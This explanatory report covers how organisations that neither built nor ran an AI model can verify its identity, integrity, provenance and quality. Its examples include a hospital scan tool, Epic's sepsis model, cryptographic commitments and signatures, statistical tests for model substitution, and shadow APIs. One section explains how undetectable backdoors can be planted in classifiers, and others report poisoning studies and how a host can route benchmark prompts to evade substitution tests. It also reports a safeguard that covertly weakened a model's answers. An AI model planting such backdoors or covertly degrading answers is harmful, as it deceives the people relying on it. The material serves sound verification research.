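# Who verifies an AI model that another organisation trained or runs

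## The organisations behind one model and the claims they make about it

An AI model is a large set of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question or a photograph, to produce an output. Often one organisation produces those numbers, another adapts them, a third runs them on its computers and a fourth acts on the results. Verifying a model across organisations means giving someone who neither built nor ran it evidence for the builders' and operators' claims about it. This requires some knowledge of how models work, who holds which part, and a few tools from cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information.

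### Making and running a model

Developers train a model by passing examples through layers of simple connected units. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can pay for that, so most start from another organisation's weights.

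Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. The Safety Report illustrates this with a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Some methods change the original weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that others leave them frozen and attach a small file of new weights called an adapter. One model name can therefore refer to several sets of weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, distinguishes between pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints (copies saved part-way through training) and the weights of fine-tuned models.

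Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. The weights need separate software to carry out the arithmetic, and according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), very small differences in that software can sometimes determine whether the model works as expected.

Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer digits, much like rounding 0.73812 to 0.74. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy is cheaper to run, and its answers differ slightly from the original's.

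Most customers never have a copy of the model's weights. They reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over a network and receive answers. Developers of closed models offer only this kind of access, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

The response to an API request depends on more than the model's weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the other parts of the system: system prompts (standing instructions that come before the customer's request), any documents the system looks up, misuse filters, inference settings, hardware and serving software. These parts and the weights make up the configuration. Providers change parts of it on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name.

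### A scan-reading tool and its four organisations

In this invented case, a developer trains a general-purpose model that handles images and text, and licenses the weights to an integrator. The integrator fine-tunes them on chest scans from several clinics to make a tool that marks suspected lung nodules and drafts a short report. It gives the fine-tuned weights to a host, a cloud company that runs the tool and charges per scan. A hospital sends its patients' scans to the tool through an API, and its radiologists read the drafts before they decide on treatment. The hospital is the user organisation, which statutes often call the deployer.

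Each of the four sees a different part. Logs here are the records that a system keeps of requests, answers and events.

| Party | Weights | Training data | Configuration | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Base weights only | Its own | None of the tool's settings | None from the hospital's use |
| Integrator | Base and fine-tuned | Its own scans, not the developer's data | Writes it | Whatever the host passes on |
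| Host | The fine-tuned copy on its machines | None | Holds it and can alter it | The fullest record of what ran |
| Hospital | None | None | Whatever the contract and manual disclose | Its own scans and the answers received |

These entries differ under other arrangements. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the integrator contributes specialised data and expertise. If the developer keeps the resulting model on its own servers, the integrator never sees the weights of its own product. The host's row can also change, as in the setup described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the chip maker's guide to running models inside protected hardware. There, the platform operator controls the machines but cannot read the weights, keys or working memory, and the model provider has no access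 to the customer's operational logs.

One organisation may hold several roles. A developer that sells access to its own model is also the host, and a hospital that buys a self-contained appliance to run on site becomes its own host. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) mentions the second case in general terms.

Real chains usually involve more than four organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The map is densest around the big providers and omits private deals, so it is weak evidence of how many suppliers a typical hospital tool has. It does support the claim that one company is often a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another, which fragments responsibility.

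Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Supply Chains* that whoever makes a component typically knows its direct sources and perhaps the sources of those, but rarely anything further back. The hospital at the end of the chain cannot work backwards from the finished tool either. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because one cannot easily tell from the result which models and datasets went into it.

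### Four claims the hospital might want checked

*Identity* is the claim that a particular set of weights, in a particular configuration, produced the answer. A model's name is weak evidence for it. Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed label they could find, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returns with its answers. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name had a fingerprint stable enough to serve as a reference, not even the dated versions meant to stay fixed. A fingerprint can change because the weights, the serving software or the hardware changed, and the customer cannot tell which.

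*Integrity* is the claim that the host carried out the computation as stated. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) use the term computational integrity for assurance that Output = Program(Input). The formula also contains an identity claim, because somebody has to fix which program is meant. The two claims are worth separating, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* when they observe that cloud customers have no guarantee that responses are correct or that the intended model produced them.

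*Provenance* is the claim about what a model started from, what data went into it, and what anyone changed afterwards. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a full training record would cover dataset versions, training code, software libraries, training settings, the type of chip, and the times and logs of the run, all tied to the exact model file the run produced.

*Quality* is the claim that the tool works and is safe here, with this hospital's scanners, patients and staff.

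People confuse these four claims because all of them are true when a deployment works as intended. A few mishaps at the hypothetical hospital show that some can be false while others are true.

Suppose the host loads exactly the integrator's weights, but a software update scales the brightness of incoming scans wrongly. Identity holds as far as the weights go, but integrity fails and the drafts are wrong. Now suppose the host runs short of chips one night and serves a smaller model under the same name, without arithmetic errors. Integrity holds, but identity fails because the host is running the wrong model.

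The host may also do everything properly while the integrator misdescribes its work, for example by telling the hospital that the training scans came from nine clinics with patients' consent when they came from two clinics and a website. The model's identity and integrity are then intact, but the claim about its provenance is false, and the tool's answers may not reveal this. In another case, the integrator's record is accurate, but the hospital's older scanner produces thicker image slices than any in the training data, and the tool misses small nodules. No check on the weights, the computation or the record will find that problem, so somebody has to test the tool on the hospital's own scans.

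The reverse also happens when the integrator installs a better version overnight without telling anyone. Detection improves, but the hospital ran its acceptance test on a version that is no longer in use. Ristea and Mavroudis divide every safety claim into two parts, that some configuration had the property and that the system in use is that configuration. A careful evaluation establishes the first part but can be useless without evidence for the second.

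Whether a quantised model counts as a new, declared version or a substitution depends on whether the host tells its customers that it has rounded the weights. If it doesn't, it has substituted one model for another, even though the copy descends from the original. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists silent quantisation, skipped layers and shortened inputs among the ways a provider could save money, and holds that customers cannot detect any of them from the visible text alone when the provider does it only occasionally.

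### Four tools

A *hash* is a short value computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can construct two files with the same hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The integrator can publish the 64-character SHA-256 hash of its weights file, and anyone with a copy can hash it to check whether the two files are identical.

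A *commitment* is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say it must be hiding, meaning the value discloses nothing about the data, and binding, meaning the committed party cannot later open it to different data. If the integrator committed to its list of training clinics today and showed the list to a regulator next year, the regulator would know that nobody had edited it in between.

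Publishing the hash of a text without adding random data commits the publisher to that text but may not keep it secret. On 29 November 2026 the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper, and by the next morning somebody had recovered the title (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, 2026). Hoskinson had not mixed in any random data, known as a salt. Without a salt, anybody can hash guesses until one matches, and a short title or a list of clinics leaves few enough guesses to try. Adding a long random number before hashing, and revealing it only when the text is revealed, makes such guessing impractical.

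A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a private key. The integrator computes the hash of its weights file and signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. The host checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have. The check fails if a single byte of the file has changed or if somebody without the private key signed it. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file, but not whether they were honest. Allen and colleagues similarly note that a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly edit, permanently keeps any entry that was wrong when recorded.

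Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in practice, and in late 2026 it became less certain that this holds for all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, now assumes that well-resourced states may be able to break at least one widely used public-key system, the type of cryptography used for signatures. It counts P-256, Curve25519 and RSA-2048 among the weaker algorithms and does not believe P-384 and RSA-4096 are at immediate risk. The US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems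 to re-sign their software with new algorithms, according to iTnews (*NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*). Anyone verifying a signed model file now has to check which algorithm was used to sign it.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns long products of small probabilities into sums. If the scan tool has written "a small" and gives "nodule" a probability of 0.90 and "scar" 0.08, the log-probabilities are about −0.11 and −2.53. A quantised copy might give "nodule" a probability of 0.86, which is a log-probability of about −0.15. Both versions print the same word, so the difference shows up only in the log-probabilities. Whoever holds the weights can compute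 the whole distribution for any input, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes this ability in its definition of an open-weight model. The hospital gets only as much of the distribution as the API returns.

### Who checks, and for whom

The verifier carries out a check, and the relying party acts on the result. The hospital is a relying party whenever a radiologist uses a draft, but it may lack the access or skill to carry out the check, and then it relies on the verifier as well as the tool.

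Every check therefore raises the questions of who performs it, what that party must be able to see and whom it must still trust. The simplest check compares the hash of the weights with the value that the integrator published. The hospital cannot perform it because it does not have the weights. The host can, but the hospital must then trust that the host hashed the file it actually runs. An outside auditor with access to the host's machines could also do it, but the hospital would then have to trust the auditor, and both would have to trust that the host did not replace the file after the audit.

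## Why trust in a model weakens when it passes to another organisation

A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading scans relies on a developer, an integrator and a host, and each handover gives it new reasons to doubt the tool. Sometimes a company cheats, but trust also weakens when everyone is honest, because a test result that held for one organisation's patients, software version or purposes may not hold for the next one's.

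### Savings the customer cannot see

The host agrees a price per scan, then decides how much computing to use on each one and keeps whatever it saves. The hospital gets a fluent draft report whichever model wrote it. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party chooses how carefully to work and another bears the consequences but cannot observe the choice.

A cheaper model can be nearly as good as the advertised one. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, reports how Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra performed on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests. The model scored 48.2 at full precision and 47.7 with quantised weights. Nvidia openly recommends the quantised version, but if a host switched to it in secret, customers would have to notice a half-point drop in performance.

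Suppose the scan tool reads 90% of scans correctly and the cheaper copy reads 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need to grade about 15,000 scans from each version. If the host used the cheaper copy for only a quarter of the scans, the hospital would need more than 200,000.

Competition can make this worse. An honest host has higher costs and no easy way to prove why, so customers who compare prices will tend to choose the dishonest one. This incentive isn't evidence that hosts cheat, so outside testers have had to measure how often hosts substitute models.

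### Test results that do not travel

A tool can also perform worse than expected even when the host runs the right weights. A well-known example is a model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and needs early treatment. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to score each inpatient's risk of sepsis.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes.

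The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At a common alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis that the model caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

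Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. A model developed that way learns to predict what clinicians already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis.

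These figures are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second in 2022, but more than 100 organisations still used the first in August 2025. Later studies of the first version mostly agree with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. It also found that Epic's index for predicting a patient's deterioration had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80, while its end-of-life index had a pooled AUC of 0.76, well below the company's 0.89.

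The second version of Epic's sepsis model performs much better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Each health system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without that tuning.

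One site's settings would not have suited another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more of them. The AUCs leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

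A model's measured performance also depends on how the disease is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. With the same patients and the same scores, the AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research and 0.85 under the CDC's. A hospital that reads only the vendor's AUC doesn't know which definition it is based on.

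### Changes after the hospital has tested

A tool that passed the hospital's own tests can still change afterwards, as it did when the integrator updated it overnight.

What users get under one model name can vary, as it did with Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic placed classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, in front of the model to catch prompts about cybersecurity, biology and AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal unless they had arranged for another model to answer.

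The Batch reported that independent evaluators could not fully test the result. Artificial Analysis found that Opus had answered about 8% of its tasks. In Vals AI's test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% and ranked second when Opus filled in for it, but scored 56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. On a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, the classifiers were triggered on about 35% of tasks. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to keep its questions private.

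Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a more visible process, in which the user sees a notice and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The checks also cover files, search results and other material the model reads, so a document can cause a switch even if nothing the user typed would have. Both accounts can be true if the notice reaches a person at a screen while a test program collects only the text of the answer. A hospital's software might well collect only the text too.

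In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier that triggers switches on biology questions, which cut those switches by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It expected far fewer switches on everyday questions such as how to interpret lab results. By then the substitute for biology questions was a newer model, Opus 5. The update reached Anthropic's own platforms first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a time different models could answer the same question to "Fable 5", depending on the host.

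This was an improvement for most users, but a hospital that had tested Fable 5 on clinical questions in July would have measured a mixture of models that no longer existed in September. A customer can also lose access to a model. Shortly after the launch, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide until it could restore access.

### Flaws that inspection cannot find

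A careful buyer might demand to inspect the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what inspection can achieve when the trainer has deliberately hidden a flaw.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier is accurate when the bank tests it on applications it has kept back. But the company has a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank's test doesn't reveal this because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits by chance.

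A backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the classifier and produces a key, and the second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier, so the definition does not cover a checker with unlimited computing power. The results depend on how much the checker can see.

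A checker with query access can submit inputs and read the answers, as a hospital can through an API. To fool this checker, the company adds a signature check to the original classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and the insignificant digits as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

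This attack works for any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. AI models found weaknesses in some cryptography in 2026, but an attacker can still use any signature scheme that remains secure. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added part, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

**Full access to the weights.** Their other construction fools a checker who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

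h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and fits only the outer weights wᵢ to the data. The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution in which the product of each gᵢ with the secret key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

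A trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a checker would have to solve lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. Even a proof that the training ran correctly would miss the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

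The result about full access covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They left open whether such a backdoor would survive training that adjusts every layer, as the training of large language models does. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

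The bank has only partial remedies. It could train the classifier a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, at a similar size, so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged. The bank could also add random noise to each application and average the answers. This works while the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger alteration.

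An attacker who controls only some of the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn the backdoor's secret rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning labels. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but whose rule the defender could not learn.

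The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Still, the result matters to the integrator, because a supplier of scans who tampers with labels leaves a rule that somebody could in principle reconstruct, while a developer who controls the whole training run may not leave one.

Screening the training data does not guarantee that a model will behave safely. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) reports that an AI model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misbehave. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that, in small models, adding clean data to poisoned data sometimes created a backdoor that the poisoned data alone had barely produced.

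### Why trust does not chain

The hospital may have good reason to trust the integrator, whose tool it has tested and whose staff it knows. The integrator may have good reason to trust the developer, after years of buying its models. That doesn't mean the hospital has good reason to trust the developer.

The integrator trusts the developer because of evidence, such as test results and past dealings, that the hospital doesn't have. The hospital knows the integrator is good at building scan tools, which is different from being good at judging developers. The integrator may also trust the developer for something the hospital doesn't need. For example, it may have checked that the base model describes images fluently but never asked whether the developer had permission to use its training data.

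In *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Abramson, Hall and colleagues (2020) describe trust as directional and specific to a context, and define it as willingness to hand over control in the belief that the other party will act in one's interest. By this definition, the integrator can be right to trust the developer even if the hospital would be wrong to. For example, a developer that supplies a fast, cheap base model serves the integrator's interests, but the hospital might have preferred a slower model that misses fewer nodules.

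Abramson and colleagues describe how, in 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Trust gave patient records to the AI company DeepMind under a contract, for an app that detects kidney failure early. The UK's data protection regulator later found the arrangement unlawful, and the team behind the app moved to Google. The reasons patients had to trust their hospital with their records did not extend to DeepMind or Google.

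A longer chain of suppliers is less reliable, even when each organisation judges its own supplier fairly well. If each of three organisations judges its supplier correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three judgements are right only about 73% of the time. The hospital often doesn't know how long the chain is.

In *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) study whether a trustworthy system stays trustworthy when somebody retrains it on different data or trains a different algorithm on the same data. They cite earlier work on inexact copies of computer systems, which found that such a copy inherits the original's violations of safety properties but may lose the safety properties that the original satisfied. In a supply chain, this would mean that a model's flaws pass to the next organisation more reliably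 than its safety properties do. For machine learning, they propose four grades of trustworthiness, depending on how many outputs the copy preserves and how closely. A fine-tuned scan tool could match its base model well by one grade and poorly by another.

The hospital can avoid the problem if the integrator passes on evidence that the hospital can check for itself. The integrator can also promise to take responsibility for the developer's failures. The hospital then relies on the integrator's promise and ability to pay, and no longer needs to judge the developer for itself.

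### Training a model with partners

In federated learning, organisations train a model together, but none of them can inspect the others' contributions. Suppose several hospitals want to train one model without sharing patient records. A coordinator sends the model to the first hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns the updated weights. The coordinator sends these to the next hospital, and so on. In other versions, all the hospitals train at once and the coordinator averages their updates.

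The records never leave the hospitals, so nobody else can check them. Abramson and colleagues point out that a dishonest participant could bias the model by training it on false data, and that the bias is hard to find afterwards because it has spread through the weights. A participant could also keep a copy of the model. The hospitals have reason to distrust the coordinator too, because it could compare the weights before and after a hospital's turn and infer something about the patients.

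Some systems protect patients' privacy further by averaging the updates while they are still encrypted, so the coordinator sees only the combined result. This makes the first problem worse because it also hides a dishonest hospital's update.

Abramson and colleagues built a prototype that checks the participants' identities. A health authority issues signed credentials to genuine hospitals, and a regulator issues them to researchers whose projects it has audited. Hospitals and researchers verify each other's credentials before they exchange any model weights. This keeps out anyone falsely claiming to be a hospital, but it doesn't show that a genuine hospital labelled its data correctly. Participants also have to trust the health authority and the regulator to issue credentials properly.

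### What reputation, repeated dealing and open weights repair

Companies that sell models have strong reasons to behave well even when nobody can check them, because a host that gets caught cheating loses customers. Suppose a host could save 2,000 euros a month by secretly serving a smaller model to a hospital whose future business is worth 60,000 euros in profit. Cheating pays only if the chance of being caught in a given month is below one in thirty. The threat of losing future business therefore works best against cheating that customers might detect, and it is weaker when the contract is about to end.

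The launch of Claude Fable 5 was a test of reputation. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the developer's document of safety disclosures, described an additional safeguard. When the system detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it would weaken the answers without telling the user. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the methods, which included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

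AI researchers objected within hours. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. According to statements that Willison quotes, flagged requests would switch openly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for any refusal.

Reputational pressure corrected the policy in about a day, but only because Anthropic had published it. Otherwise, users would have struggled to detect weaker answers to 3 in 10,000 requests. They do sometimes notice broader changes on their own. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in the year when Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool and the tool's performance seemed to drop.

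Reputation and repeated dealing do little about the sepsis model's problem, because Epic's figures could mislead a Michigan hospital even if Epic was honest. Local testing addresses the problem and doesn't strictly require an open model. The Michigan researchers evaluated Epic's proprietary model using the scores it gave their own patients. Singh still called for more open-source models, which outsiders can validate easily and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

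Open weights help most with changes made to a model after testing. A hospital that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines decides when to update, and no host can quietly substitute a cheaper copy. If it hires a host instead, it can still check the host's answers against those of a reference copy. It can also test the base model directly and rely less on the integrator's opinion of the developer. All this takes staff and equipment that many hospitals lack. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a kind of backdoor that a developer could plant and the hospital could fail to find even with full access to the weights.

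## Testing a hosted model from the outside

A customer who reaches a model only through an API can send prompts and study the answers. A different model, or the same model with rounded (quantised) weights, answers slightly differently on average, so the answers carry some evidence of identity. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable, however. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with several models and learned at most the name of the model family and its developer. Questions about size or quantisation succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a host can put a false name in the system prompt.

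Exam scores were little better at detecting changes to a model. Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and a copy with 8-bit weights scored 77.84%. Comparing answers word for word wrongly flags honest hosts. Even with randomness switched off, commercial hosts' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those the same models produced on the researchers' own machines.

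Testers collect many answers from the host and many from a trusted copy of the model, then check whether one model could plausibly have written both sets.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Write P(y|x) for the probability that the genuine model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) for the probability that the host does. The null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong, is that the host is honest:

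H₀: P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x in the test.

Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest host, and the power is how often it catches a dishonest one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between P and Q with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt it is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)],

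where y and y′ are two answers from the genuine model, z and z′ are two answers from the host, E means the average, and k scores how alike two answers are. Their best choice for k was the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token:

k(y, z) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = zᵢ}.

If one model wrote both sets of answers, an answer resembles the other set as much as its own, and the terms cancel. Suppose a tester asks for a three-word description of one scan and gets these answers, where each word counts as one token.

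| Genuine model | Host |
|---|---|
| small left nodule | tiny left nodule |
| small right nodule | tiny right opacity |
| small left scar | tiny left opacity |

The three pairs within the genuine set share 2, 2 and 1 words, an average of 5/3. The host's three pairs share 1, 2 and 2, also an average of 5/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each side share 7 words in total, an average of 7/9. The estimated MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 7/9 = 16/9, or about 1.78.

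A permutation test shows whether 1.78 is large by measuring how much the figure would vary by chance, and it needs no theory about language. The tester pools all six answers, splits them at random into two groups of three, and computes the MMD again. If the host is honest, the real grouping is equivalent to a random split. There are ten ways to split the six answers. The real split gives 1.78, the next highest gives 0.67, and the average over all ten is exactly zero.

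The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the real one, here 1 in 10. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the tester can't accuse the host, even though the word "small" never appeared in the host's answers. With three answers a side, the p-value can never be lower than 1 in 10. With four a side there are 35 splits, so it could fall to about 3%.

Real tests use more prompts and longer answers, and they compare only answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues had the model continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per passage and 50 tokens per answer. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power to detect quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%.

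The Hamming kernel compares outputs one position at a time, so it cannot detect differences that lie only in how words are combined. Suppose the genuine model says "left nodule" half the time and "right scar" the other half, while the host says "left scar" and "right nodule" equally often. Each word appears in each position at the same rate for both, so the MMD is zero even though the two never give the same answer.

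### What the early tests found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, covering four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that nobody at the company saw the results before publication.

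A failed test shows a difference but not its cause. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, is enough to make a model fail. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter a model's output. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about any particular host today, but they establish that well-known companies were serving altered versions of named models, mostly without saying so.

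The test's power also varied widely around the median of 77.4%. It detected 8-bit quantisation every time in Llama 3 70B but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely more often than it would flag an honest host. Cai and colleagues repeated the test on smaller models and found that its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%.

They also trained classifiers to recognise a model from its prose. For each of four models, they collected 10,000 training answers per version and asked the classifier to separate the original from a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, which is about chance. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on unrelated models in earlier work, so it can detect differences in style, but quantisation did not change the style enough for it to detect.

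A host that wants to avoid detection can easily send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test worked well against full substitution on the larger models, but its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy. The host can also easily recognise famous benchmark questions by matching their text, then send those to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. A hospital testing with its own everyday prompts would be harder to spot than an auditor using a published question set.

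Log-probabilities give a much stronger signal than text, but the tester needs its own copy of the model to compare them with, and the host decides whether to return them. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably exposes a host determined to avoid detection, and they saw more promise in trusted hardware.

### Resold access to frontier models

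Substitution seems most common among resellers. OpenAI, Google and others restrict where they sell access, and a market of unofficial intermediaries has grown in response. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. Starting from the code published with research papers, they found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

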